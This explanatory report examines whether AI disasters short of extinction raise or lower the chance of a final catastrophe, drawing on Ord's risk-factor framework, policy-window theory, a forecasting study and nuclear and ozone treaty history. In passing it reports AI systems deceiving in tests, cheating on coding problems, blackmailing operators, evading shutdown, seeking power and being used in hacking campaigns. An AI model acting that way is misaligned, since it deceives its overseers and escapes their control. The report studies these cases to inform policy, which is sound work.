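# Whether AI disasters short of extinction make a final catastrophe more or less likely

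## What the question asks and how to test an answer

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause serious damage long before it causes anything from which humanity cannot recover. Researchers who worry about human extinction or permanent collapse disagree about whether such damage would make those outcomes more or less likely. Some expect a bad enough accident to frighten governments and companies into caution. Others expect it to start an arms race or a war, or to use up the trust and money that people would need in the next emergency.

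Suppose a utility lets an AI system balance the load on its grid, and during a cold week in January the system makes a series of bad decisions that leave ten million people without electricity for nine days. Two thousand of them die before power is restored. The same blackout could lead to very different futures. In one, investigators publish the cause within a month, the countries that lead in AI agree to keep such systems away from critical infrastructure until outside testers have cleared them, and developers slow down. In another, investigators cannot rule out sabotage, ministers blame a rival state, and the government tells its laboratories to build stronger systems quickly and skip the tests that delay them.

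### The terms

The blackout is a setback, meaning AI-related damage that is serious but leaves humanity able to recover. A far larger disaster would also be a setback if the survivors could rebuild. An existential catastrophe, or final catastrophe, is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it in *The Precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted by Convergence Analysis in *Are existential risks just about humanity?* In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) interpret this definition as covering lasting stagnation, dystopia and irreversible collapses of society, as well as extinction.

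Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide final catastrophes into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment. In the last of these, people live on, perhaps comfortably, but have lost all influence over where civilisation goes and any realistic means of regaining it. For Sienicki and Sienicki, recovery requires only that enough capacity for a viable human future survives or can return, even if today's institutions or technologies do not. They also point out that disempowerment can begin without an acute disaster, so some routes to a final catastrophe may contain no setback that anyone would notice.

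The blackout is far from the border between the two categories, but that border is not sharp. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys several usable definitions, which differ over whether to judge an event by its prospects or by how things turn out, and over whether to measure the loss of potential or of expected value. A disaster that left humanity a one-in-ten chance of recovery could be an existential catastrophe on one definition and, if humanity did recover, a setback on another.

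A warning shot is an event short of existential catastrophe that sharply raises concern about a larger danger to come. Some writers use the term more narrowly. The entry *Warning shot* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, reserves it for a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by increasing concern about future catastrophes. That definition settles the question in advance, because a disaster that raised concern but increased existential risk would not count as a warning shot. The wider definition leaves the effect open. Not every setback becomes a warning shot, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists surprise, attribution to AI and public hostility to further development among the conditions for an effective one.

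A near miss is an event that could have caused great harm but did not. If an engineer had noticed the grid system's errors on the first evening and switched the system off, the episode would have been a near miss and possibly a warning shot, but not a setback.

An existential risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of existential catastrophe without itself being one. Ord measures the size of a factor as a difference between two conditional probabilities. With X for existential catastrophe and F for the factor:

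contribution of F = P(X | F at its present level) − P(X | F removed)

Ord explained the idea with a thought experiment in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a podcast interview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In it, pressing a button makes a war between great powers impossible for the next century and changes nothing else. Ord guessed that this would remove about a tenth of all existential risk over that period. He puts the total at one in six, so the threat of such a war contributes about one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points. He also guessed that climate change contributes about 0.1% as a direct cause of existential catastrophe this century and between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor, so its indirect effect may be larger than its direct one. These contributions need not add up to the total risk, because removing one factor changes how much another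 matters.

Ord's figure for war covers the present threat of war, so it already includes the chance that no war happens. The question about setbacks concerns the risk after one has occurred. The difference can be large. If the chance of a great-power war this century were one in three (an invented figure), a war that did break out would have to add about five percentage points of risk to account for Ord's 1.7. The effect of a setback is therefore the risk once it has happened, minus the risk in a world where it did not. If the result is negative, the setback is what the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* calls a security factor, something that lowers the probability of existential catastrophe.

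Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen applied Ord's concept to AI systems that existed or were close to deployment in 2022. They argued, for instance, that a growing sense of an AI arms race could hinder international coordination and weaken the incentive to take precautions. They described mostly harmful routes and explicitly did not assess the net effect, so their paper gives reason to think that such routes exist, but not that they outweigh the helpful ones.

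### Evidence of danger and cause of danger

People usually raise their estimate of the danger after hearing of a disaster. This can be because the disaster revealed that the world was already more dangerous than they thought, or because it made the world more dangerous. Only the second reason bears on whether disasters short of extinction make a final catastrophe more likely.

80,000 Hours illustrates how evidence works with a die rolled out of sight. The chance that it shows a two is one in six, and a hint that the number is even raises the chance to one in three without changing the die. Suppose the defect behind the blackout is also in the control systems of forty other utilities. The blackout likewise reveals a defect that was already there. If that January had been mild, the forty utilities would be running the same faulty software and nobody would know. A forecaster who learns of the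 blackout has good reason to worry more, even though the blackout may make the world safer by prompting the utilities to look for the fault.

So the comparison has to be between the same world with and without the setback, keeping the same AI systems, hidden flaws and rivals. Conditional probabilities do not guarantee this. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* points out that P(X | Y) > P(X) holds exactly when P(Y | X) > P(Y), since both inequalities amount to P(X and Y) > P(X) × P(Y). If setbacks make existential catastrophe more probable in this sense, then existential catastrophe also makes setbacks more probable, even though extinction does not cause the blackouts that came before it. The essay takes this symmetry as a reason to doubt that risks and risk factors differ much, but it seems a better reason to doubt that the inequality alone can identify a cause. Sienicki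 and Sienicki similarly warn that an identity between probabilities does not show that a catastrophe helps cause the final outcome. Ord's button avoids this problem because it changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

Forecasts often combine the two effects. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports a study that asked people sceptical of AI risk how they would revise their estimates after an escalating series of warning shots that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. Their estimate rose only from 0.10% to 0.25%. The post argues that the sceptics' faith in a strong public reaction is an unconvincing explanation, since even a ten-year global pause would end. But if they were even partly counting on such a reaction, the 0.25% combines an increase for what the disasters would reveal with a reduction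 for what people would do in response.

To separate them, forecasters could also estimate how high the risk would have been if the disasters had never happened, given everything the disasters revealed. If the sceptics had answered 0.40% (again an invented number), their 0.25% would mean that they expected the disasters to lower the risk. An answer of 0.15% would mean that they expected the disasters to raise it.

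The same confusion can arise in any reading of history. A careless industry tends to have many small accidents and also a higher chance of a large one, so a count of how often small disasters came before large ones would make the small ones look more harmful than they were. History can show more directly how people responded to small disasters, which matters because what people learn from a setback has effects when they act on it.

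### The sum over responses

Those responses fall roughly into three kinds. Restraint is slower or safer AI development, whether by agreement, by law or by a developer's own choice. Escalation is a response that raises the stakes of a conflict or the speed of a race. The third possibility is that nothing much changes. Real responses will be messier, with one country passing laws while its rival builds faster, and a fuller model would give such mixtures their own entries. The working formula is the same however many there are:

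risk with a setback = sum over responses of P(response | setback) × P(X | response)

The risk without a setback is the same sum, but it uses the probability of each response when no setback occurs. Those probabilities are not zero, because governments sometimes regulate or race even without a disaster.

All the numbers in the following table are invented. They serve only to show how the sum behaves.

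| Response | Risk of existential catastrophe after it | Probability without a setback | Probability with a setback, case A | Probability with a setback, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 5% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| No change | 10% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Escalation | 20% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Total risk | | 10.5% | 11% | 9.5% |

Without a setback, the three products are 0.5, 8 and 2 percentage points, for a total risk of 10.5%. In case A, they are 2, 3 and 6 points, for a total of 11%. The setback raises the total risk in case A even though it makes restraint four times as likely and the most likely response. In case B, restraint is ten percentage points more likely than in case A and escalation is ten points less likely, so the total falls to 9.5%.

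The reason is that, compared with no change, escalation raises the risk by ten points, while restraint lowers it by only five. A setback therefore lowers the total risk only if it adds more than twice as much to the probability of restraint as to the probability of escalation. It does so in case B, where it adds 40 points to restraint and 10 to escalation, but not in case A, where it adds 30 and 20. So showing that a disaster would probably lead to regulation doesn't settle whether it would lower the total risk.

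The answer depends just as much on the risk that follows each response. If the probabilities stay as in case A but escalation leads to a 15% risk instead of 20%, the total is 10% without a setback and 9.5% with one, so the setback now lowers the risk. Restraint might also lapse after a few years, a concern raised in the LessWrong post, and bring the risk down only to 8%. With escalation back at 20%, the total is then 10.8% without a setback and 12.2% with one. How long restraint lasts, and whether it covers the systems that matter, can matter as much as how often it happens.

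Nobody has measured these quantities. There are historical cases of how governments responded to disasters, but no existential catastrophe from which to estimate the risk after each response. *A critique of The Precipice*, a four-author response to Ord's comparisons of risks, argues that there is no evidence that forecasting is useful more than about five years ahead. Its authors disagreed about whether unreliable numbers are better than none or just create false confidence. The formula is more reliable for showing which facts would change the answer than for calculating a total.

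The sum also assumes that the setback affects only which response occurs, and that may well be false. It puts the risk after restraint at 5% whether or not ten million people have just gone nine days without power. But a setback can also damage a society's ability to cope by killing experts, using up public money and distracting the officials who would have to deal with the next problem. Ord describes climate change as a stressor of this kind. He suggested to 80,000 Hours that the strain on governments and international institutions might raise the largest risks, such as those from AI and engineered pandemics, by something like a tenth, though he said he was only sketching a possibility. If the setback in case B raised the risk after every response by a tenth, the total would rise from 9.5% to 10.45%, which would cancel nearly all the benefit of the extra restraint.

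To allow for this, the last term of the formula must become P(X | response, setback), a separate risk for each response in a damaged world. This correction could lower the risk as well as raise it, since a country that has lived through one long blackout may have bought generators and rehearsed for the next. According to the accumulative hypothesis, repeated moderate damage weakens a society until a further shock destroys it, so the correction is upward and grows with each setback. Ord is wary of arguments that require two disasters. Two independent events that each have a one in a hundred chance will coincide only one time in ten thousand, so such an argument works only if the first disaster makes the second much more likely or much deadlier.

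## How a setback could bring restraint

Several things have to happen before a disaster leads to restraint. In the nine-day blackout, for example, the ten million people without power would notice it, but investigators would still have to trace it to the AI system that balanced the grid and persuade officials and voters that they had found the right cause. Enough of them would then have to conclude that the danger extends beyond one utility. Politicians would have to take up the issue while the public still cared, and somebody would have to propose a measure they could pass.

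If each of these five steps (notice, blame, belief, political attention and a ready measure) has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of restraint is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. The 80% figure is invented, but the example shows that restraint can be unlikely even when each step is likely. A one-in-three chance could still be a large improvement if restraint was improbable without the disaster.

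If nobody connects a blackout caused by AI with AI, probably nothing changes, but if the whole country is furious and blames a rival state, the anger feeds escalation. A disaster that gets the public's attention but is blamed on the wrong culprit can therefore do more harm than one that people barely notice.

### How policy windows open

The American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how health and transport questions reached the agenda in Washington, gave the best-known account of the last steps. He described three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix, often because of a statistic or a sudden event. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and lobby groups work out proposals, sometimes years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections,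 changes of government, the national mood and pressure from organised interests. A policy window opens when a change in the problem or politics stream gives somebody the chance to join all three. Kingdon called the people who join them policy entrepreneurs.

The blackout would supply a problem, but the policy stream would have to supply a solution, such as a draft rule that outside testers must clear any AI system before a utility connects it to the grid, along with an agency to enforce it. If no such draft exists, officials will probably take a proposal that does, such as a subsidy for backup generators. They may not have long to choose, because another crisis can draw attention away, or the government can pass a modest measure and consider the matter settled. Writing a good rule usually takes longer than a policy window stays open, so much of the work has to be done before the disaster.

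After a disaster, governments may adopt a proposal that has little to do with the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) give the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001 in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The United States responded in part by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to overthrow it and saw an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could use a small AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But people in several governments would have to want the ban beforehand.

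### Eight criteria for a useful warning

Researchers who favour a halt to frontier AI development, the building of ever more capable general systems, proposed in 2026 a set of eight criteria for judging possible warning shots. They cover the whole route from the event to the response:

- Likely: the event could plausibly happen, given what is known about AI and the people who use it.
- Timely: it happens while people can still prevent the larger danger.
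- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: its effects arrive over a short enough period for society to experience a single moment.
- Unexpected: it departs far enough from what people believed that they reconsider, instead of putting it down to bad luck.
- Attribution: people believe that progress in AI helped to cause it. Politically this belief matters more than whether it is true.
- Backlash: people turn against further AI development instead of becoming keener on it.
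- Response availability: a legitimate and well-formed policy exists, well-placed people support it, and the easier policies have already proved inadequate.

In Kingdon's terms, backlash belongs to the politics stream, and whether a response is available belongs to the policy stream. Most of the other factors determine whether the public sees a problem and which problem it sees.

Some of the criteria conflict. The event must surprise the public, but specialists must have foreseen it well enough to have a policy ready. A more visceral event is also likely to be more damaging, which leaves governments with less time and money for anything beyond the emergency. The researchers count a warning as successful only if it leads to action that is effective against superintelligence. A disaster could fall short of that high standard and still bring some useful restraint.

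### A pandemic started with AI help

A pandemic seems the most obvious example of a setback that could bring restraint. A small group could use an AI system to help it make and release a dangerous virus. The likelihood of this is uncertain, but AI systems can already help with some of the relevant work. Developers' safeguards against such misuse are imperfect, and nobody can reliably enforce safeguards on a model that anyone can download and alter. A severe outbreak would also be visceral, sudden and, for most people, unexpected.

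Restraint might come too late. After a disaster, governments would be trying to keep hospitals open and food moving, while AI companies, whose staff can mostly work from home, might carry on at nearly full speed. If powerful systems were only a year or two away, the emergency could take up the time governments had left to regulate them.

Attribution is a more serious difficulty. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and nobody has settled where the influenza pandemic of 1918 began. Even if investigators proved that someone had built the new virus, its genome might carry no trace of AI assistance. The best evidence would be the conversation in which the attacker asked for help, but investigators might never find it. A company may keep old conversations only if its software flagged them as dangerous, and a conversation that got past the safeguards may well have gone unflagged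 too. The company might also prefer to hide what it found. The attacker might have spread the questions over several accounts and models, or used a downloaded model that left no record with any company.

Even if investigators overcame all this and found the conversation, backlash wouldn't be assured. Companies have long advertised AI's benefits for medicine, and researchers would probably be using AI to design the vaccine. Many people would conclude that the world urgently needed better AI for pandemic defence.

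The most readily available policies would also be about pandemics: stockpiles of protective equipment, plans for distributing vaccines, wastewater monitoring, cleaner indoor air and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. These are worthwhile, but they would not change AI development. Governments may not even adopt them. They have paid for surprisingly little of this protection since COVID-19, which caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares add that by August 2025 there was still no global ban on research that makes viruses more lethal or contagious, although few scientists do it and a laboratory leak remained a possible origin of the pandemic. They suspect that partisanship had made the issue harder to deal with.

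A pandemic therefore does best on the criteria that depend on how much harm it causes, and worst on those that would direct the response towards AI. More deaths would not obviously help with attribution or backlash.

### An attack on infrastructure

An AI-aided cyberattack on power, water or fuel supplies is likely, because people managed such attacks before capable AI agents existed. In 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States, and the company suspended deliveries and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. AI now does more of the work. In 2025 the developer Anthropic partly disrupted a hacking campaign in which its own coding agent had carried out most of the operation. The main reasons to doubt that a major attack will happen are that defenders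 may use AI to find and repair weaknesses first, and that criminals may not want the attention it would bring. Because the capabilities already exist, such an attack could come early enough to serve as a useful warning.

Whether people would react viscerally to a setback depends on whom it inconveniences. The Colonial Pipeline attack did no physical damage and never reached the pipeline's controls, but Americans remember the queues at petrol stations. The attack in Ukraine interfered with the power grid but left little impression outside the security profession.

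An AI cyberattack may not prompt restraint, because it may not seem sudden or surprising. Cyberattacks have been growing for decades, and experts, novelists and film-makers have been predicting worse ones for almost as long. Residents of a town that loses its water for a day may see this as just another cyberattack. An attack would surprise people only if it did exceptional damage or the AI showed an ability that few had thought it had.

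Investigators can trace a cyberattack to AI more easily than they can a virus. Those investigating a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 had a clear sign of AI involvement, because the attackers' code changed faster than people could have written it. Developers can also sometimes recognise an attack in their own records, as Anthropic did. But even when investigators can prove that an attacker used AI, the public may direct most of its anger elsewhere. If a hostile state turned off the power during a confrontation, voters would blame the state. If criminals did it, developers could argue that defenders need the same capabilities, which is a reason to build faster.

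Companies and governments know how to repair software, share information about threats and give defenders early access to new models. Limits on the models themselves would be harder to win support for until those measures had visibly failed. Enough disruption could make that failure clear, but by then people might also be used to the disruption.

The January blackout would be more likely to provoke a backlash than either of these attacks, because it is an accident with no human villain. But the developer could still blame the utility and its engineers, and would have every reason to.

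### What would change people's minds

The middle step of the chain, where people revise their beliefs, is the one with some data. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven people who were sceptical of existential risk from AI and eleven who were concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, and two domain experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, argued online and met in pairs by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

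At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. The definition of existential catastrophe was narrower than this report's. It covered extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not a future in which people survive without control over what happens to them.

The participants then considered events that might happen by 2030. They estimated each event's probability and the risk of catastrophe if it happened, and the researchers calculated the risk that each person's answers implied if it did not. Most of these forecasts took about ten minutes each, but four took about an hour each. The table gives group medians for some of the events.

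| Event by 2030 | Chance of event, concerned | Chance of event, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics | Risk if not, concerned | Risk if not, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot (quick) | 17% | 3% | 32% | 0.25% | 22% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots (quick) | 9% | 0.2% | 37% | 0.32% | 23.3% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots (in depth) | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% | 23.4% | 0.10% |
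| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown (in depth) | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% | 22.8% | 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power (quick) | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.20% | 17.8% | 0.12% |
| Cyberattacks (quick) | 20% | 10% | 21% | 0.12% | 21% | 0.10% |
| Enforced international pause of at least six months (quick) | 5% | 3% | 9% | 0.09% | 21.8% | 0.10% |

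"Escalating warning shots" meant two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. After such a series, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was 0.32% in the quick forecast and 1.3% in the longer one. The second figure is thirteen times their starting point, though still low. The LessWrong post gave 0.25% for this scenario, but that figure matches the row for a single warning shot. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that an escalating series would prove the sceptics wrong on two counts, because they tended to think that AI was unlikely to do serious harm by 2030 and that society would respond well to early signs of such harm.

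In the quick forecast, an escalating series raised the concerned group's median to 37%, while in the longer one it lowered the median to 17%. Perhaps they used the hour they had for the longer forecast to consider how governments would react. But the group had only eleven people, so a few of them changing their minds could move the median a long way, and the difference is weak evidence.

Some participants explained how the two effects compete. On the question about AI that can copy itself and evade shutdown, one concerned participant said a positive finding would make her less worried, because it would mean evaluators were good enough to catch the behaviour by 2030. Another thought such a finding would make an adequate policy response more likely but would also mean dangerous AI was closer, and didn't know which mattered more. A sceptic expected people to respond by strengthening their safeguards.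 The concerned group's median hardly changed.

These figures also combine an event's effects with what the event would reveal about the world. Participants were not told whether to hold the rest of the world fixed, and Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most did not. The concerned group's 9% figure after an international pause therefore partly reflects other features of a world in which countries can enforce a pause.

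The study also suggests that people learn from events partly by watching people they trust. For the sceptics, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether superforecasters as a group would come to judge the risk to be much higher. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what people intend, would halve their estimates. The median sceptic would not change their own estimate at all in response to those researchers. So after a disaster, the two groups may need to hear from different people, and an investigation led by people whom only one side trusts might not persuade the other.

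People can also change their minds without a disaster. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited the reaction of policymakers and the public as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown had begun to look more achievable. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and regulators were starting to pay attention. The release had some of the effect that people hope a warning shot would have. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one of the groups' main disagreements was over how well society would respond to danger. The sceptics were confident in that response, and later events can test whether they were right.

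### How warnings go to waste

A near miss may be the worst outcome for learning. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making at Georgetown University, ran a series of experiments on near misses. In one, participants controlled a Mars rover and chose between driving on through a dust storm, which might wreck the rover, and stopping until the storm passed. They all had the same information about the chance of damage, but some also learned that rovers had come through earlier storms unharmed. Those participants accepted the stated odds but worried less about them, and they were more willing to drive on.

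In another experiment, participants judged the manager of a space mission who had made the same questionable decisions in every version of the story. They judged him harshly when the mission failed, but when luck alone saved it, they treated him much like a manager whose mission had gone well.

These were individual choices in imagined situations, and a government with a safety agency may do better. But the mistake can easily arise when managers record the outcome instead of the fault. In the version of the blackout where an engineer notices the grid system's errors on the first evening and switches it off, suppose her company had thought it equally likely that the system was a bad one, which makes such errors in half of all cold weeks, or a good one, which makes them in a tenth. If managers record only that the lights stayed on, and treat this as a week without errors, the probability that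 they have a bad system falls from 50% to 36%. If they record that the errors occurred and someone happened to be watching, it rises to 83%.

How people describe the event therefore matters. Later experiments by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people become more careful when they see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and less careful when they see it as one that was avoided. A developer reporting an incident in its own product has an obvious reason to describe it the second way.

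A further difficulty with AI is that early misbehaviour often looks silly. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened its users. It couldn't carry out the threats, so people made jokes and songs about it, and Microsoft adjusted the product. An AI that tries to deceive someone and fails will generally look incompetent. Harmless demonstrations of danger may therefore seldom be convincing.

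People can also get used to AI incidents as they recur. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AI systems cheated on coding problems, behaved deceptively in tests, or tried to blackmail their operators in laboratory scenarios. They recall that around 2010 people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. The actual response was muted. Each case was a little worse than the last, but people compared it with the last case rather than with what they would once have found alarming. The response to armed robots has been similar. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, and most of the coverage treated this as news about the defence industry.

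After a plane crash or an explosion at a plant, investigators often find a history of smaller faults that staff had come to accept because nothing terrible followed. Safety engineers call this the normalisation of deviance. A series of small AI incidents might therefore make restraint after the next one less likely. It could also make restraint more likely, if investigators published enough detail about each incident for people to see the pattern.

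### Whether to wait, and what to prepare

A warning shot, meaning a failure before the final catastrophe, could bring restraint because governments are generally better at responding to harm that has happened than to harm that someone predicts. Such a failure also looks more likely than it once did. Early writers on AI risk often imagined a single system that would hide its intentions until it was strong enough to win. Developers now replace their models every few months, and a model that expected to be replaced might act too early. Current systems are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one of them might attempt something dangerous and fail because of a weakness it had not recognised. The AI agent attacks of 2026 have made it more plausible that systems too weak to take over can still misbehave in public.

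Engineers could also learn from such failures, just as accident investigators have made flying safer. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the comparison because they think AI developers understand their systems too poorly to learn much from failures. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, with pure oxygen and flammable materials making the fire worse. Six of the seven missions it later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers train their systems rather than assembling them from parts they understand, and when a system misbehaves, they usually train it further until the behaviour becomes rare.

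Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to recover, so any warning must come from a much weaker system. Companies could then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping with a bioweapon, the companies might say that a more intelligent AI would have seen through the trick. This is a strong objection to relying on accidents for technical lessons, but a weaker one to hoping that they lead to political restraint, because a government can stop the project that caused a failure without understanding the failure. The Iraq example even suggests that the government doesn't have to identify the right culprit.

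Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, expected a warning shot to do more harm than good. He defined a warning shot as an event about as sudden as the 11 September attacks and at least a tenth as deadly and shocking. He argued that fear would make people more worried without helping them understand the problem better. Frightened people make hasty decisions, and hasty rules can last. The strictest rules would probably come from the most safety-conscious countries, so they might slow careful developers and leave reckless ones ahead. For a case in which general AI would otherwise arrive in 2050 with a 1% chance of going well, he roughly estimated that a warning shot in 2023 would have an 85% chance of making no major difference, a 12% chance of making things a lot worse and a 3% chance of making them a lot better. He described such guesses as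 unstable and said that his colleagues would give quite different ones.

Even taken at face value, these probabilities aren't quite enough to determine whether a shock would help or hurt on balance. If the chance of a good outcome is only 1%, a bad reaction can lower it by at most one percentage point. With a 12% chance of a bad reaction, the expected loss is at most 0.12 points. A good reaction with a 3% chance would offset this if it raised the chance of a good outcome by four points, to 5%. Bensinger expected the benefits to be modest, so he might doubt that a gain this large is realistic. But someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless has less to lose from an unpredictable shock than someone who thinks it is going fairly well, and Bensinger acknowledged that desperate circumstances can justify such gambles.

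A third group thinks the reaction could go either way and wants to influence it in advance. Some campaigners for a pause emphasise public education, because they think a disaster warns only people who already know what it would mean, while everyone else sees a software fault or a power cut. They also object to hoping for disasters, since the purpose of their work is to prevent them. Others want politicians, officials and companies to say now which events would change their minds, and ideally to commit to a response. People may find it easier to agree on a trigger before they know whose product will set it off. Researchers could also design demonstrations of dangerous behaviour for particular audiences, and ask those audiences beforehand what result would convince them.

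Kingdon's account adds that legislation must be already written and have well-placed supporters. Pandemics are hard to trace, which suggests also preparing rules on how long developers must keep records and when they must show them to investigators. Yudkowsky and Soares want preparations too, but they would try to stop frontier development without waiting for a warning. Much of the work is the same either way, because drafting a treaty and persuading a minister are useful whether or not a disaster comes.

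Preparing for a warning shot has risks. People who expect one to help their cause may exaggerate weak evidence or even be tempted to manufacture an incident, and after a few false alarms they might not be believed when a real one comes. It is also hard to choose which event should trigger action. One researcher said an AI would have to take control of a data centre to change his mind. By then it might be too late, but if the trigger is a failed attempt in a laboratory, many people will say that nothing happened.

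## What past disasters did for international cooperation

If one country responds to an AI disaster by slowing its own companies, developers elsewhere can carry on. Lasting restraint would therefore probably need an agreement between competing governments, which is harder to get than a domestic law. Some past disasters led to international agreements and others didn't. Three serious nuclear power accidents had very different results, even though they happened in the same industry and with the same international agency in place.

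### Three reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault, other mechanical failures and operators' mistakes melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier and probably added to the fear. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, reports in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the small releases of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

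The United States changed a great deal at home after the Three Mile Island accident. Following a presidential commission's report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reformed operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. The government approved no new commercial reactor until 2012. The accident did not cause all of these changes. AI Impacts, a research group that has catalogued historical warning signs, describes it as reinforcing a trend, since the NRC dated from 1975 and companies had already cancelled many planned plants.

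After the Three Mile Island accident, other governments wanted information more than a treaty. The State Department sent them reports from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, France and the Netherlands sent observers, and regulators in several countries improved training and emergency drills. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, was already planning teams to review safety at individual plants. The accident sped up those plans, according to NucNet's *Three Mile Island led to sweeping and permanent changes*, and in 1982 the IAEA launched the teams, which visit only at the host country's request. The harm had stayed in Pennsylvania, and American regulators didn't need other countries' agreement to fix the faults the accident exposed.

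The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material as far as Scandinavia and Germany. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant noticed abnormal radiation, and Moscow acknowledged the accident only under pressure from Sweden. It then played down the damage and did not disclose the full extent until 25 August.

By that time, two treaties were in draft. The IAEA's governors had held a special session and called in government experts. According to an article published by the IAEA, experts from 62 countries wrote both drafts within five weeks, by mid-August. Governments adopted the treaties on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* came into force a month later. It requires a country to report the time, place and nature of any accident that could send a significant amount of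 radiation across a border. The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, in force from February 1987, sets out how countries can ask each other for experts and equipment.

The experts could work so fast because much of the text already existed. A group of specialists had met in June 1982 to discuss cooperation after nuclear accidents. Its recommendations led to guidelines on mutual help in January 1984, and then to the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). When governments signed the notification treaty, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that it was based on the reporting guidelines, which the Soviet Union had helped write. Soviet diplomats therefore had to accept a binding version of advice that their own country had helped draft.

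The IAEA also gave both sides of the Cold War a place to negotiate. The Soviet Union was already a member, but it might have refused an invitation to a conference called by Western governments. Treaties usually take longer without such a forum. The Mine Ban Treaty took 14 months to negotiate even with a fast-track procedure, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a far more complicated text, took nine years.

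The two nuclear treaties are binding but undemanding. Neither limits how many reactors a country may build or sets rules for running them. A country asked for help decides for itself whether it can give any. The duty to report an accident applies only when radiation could cross a border, and some governments worried that this was too loose to prevent another delay like Moscow's. The head of the Soviet delegation said the delay happened because officials had not grasped the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would spread abroad. A government that made the same mistake today could be just as late without breaking the treaty. Most nuclear-armed states also resisted a duty to report minor accidents with their weapons.

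The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 received the top rating on the international scale of nuclear accidents, the same as Chernobyl. It led only to a non-binding action plan, even though the IAEA still existed and nobody doubted which plant had released the radiation. This may be because most of the harm fell on Japan, or because the treaties of 1986 had already filled the most obvious gap in international law, so governments had less reason to write new ones. A single case can't show which mattered more, but it does show that the severity of an accident is a poor guide to what governments will agree to afterwards.

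### The ozone layer, epidemics and Cuba

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. For a decade the chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits the production of CFCs. Every country has since ratified it, and the world has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

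The ozone hole made the problem urgent, but the negotiators already had most of what they needed. The UN Environment Programme had a framework for negotiations and a director, Mostafa Tolba, who was good at finding compromises. DuPont, a leading producer of CFCs, had opposed limits but came to support them when it saw that it could profit from replacements. This removed the strongest political obstacle in the United States. George Shultz, the secretary of state, found the science convincing and helped win over an administration that generally disliked regulation. The Montreal Protocol started with moderate limits that governments could tighten later, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

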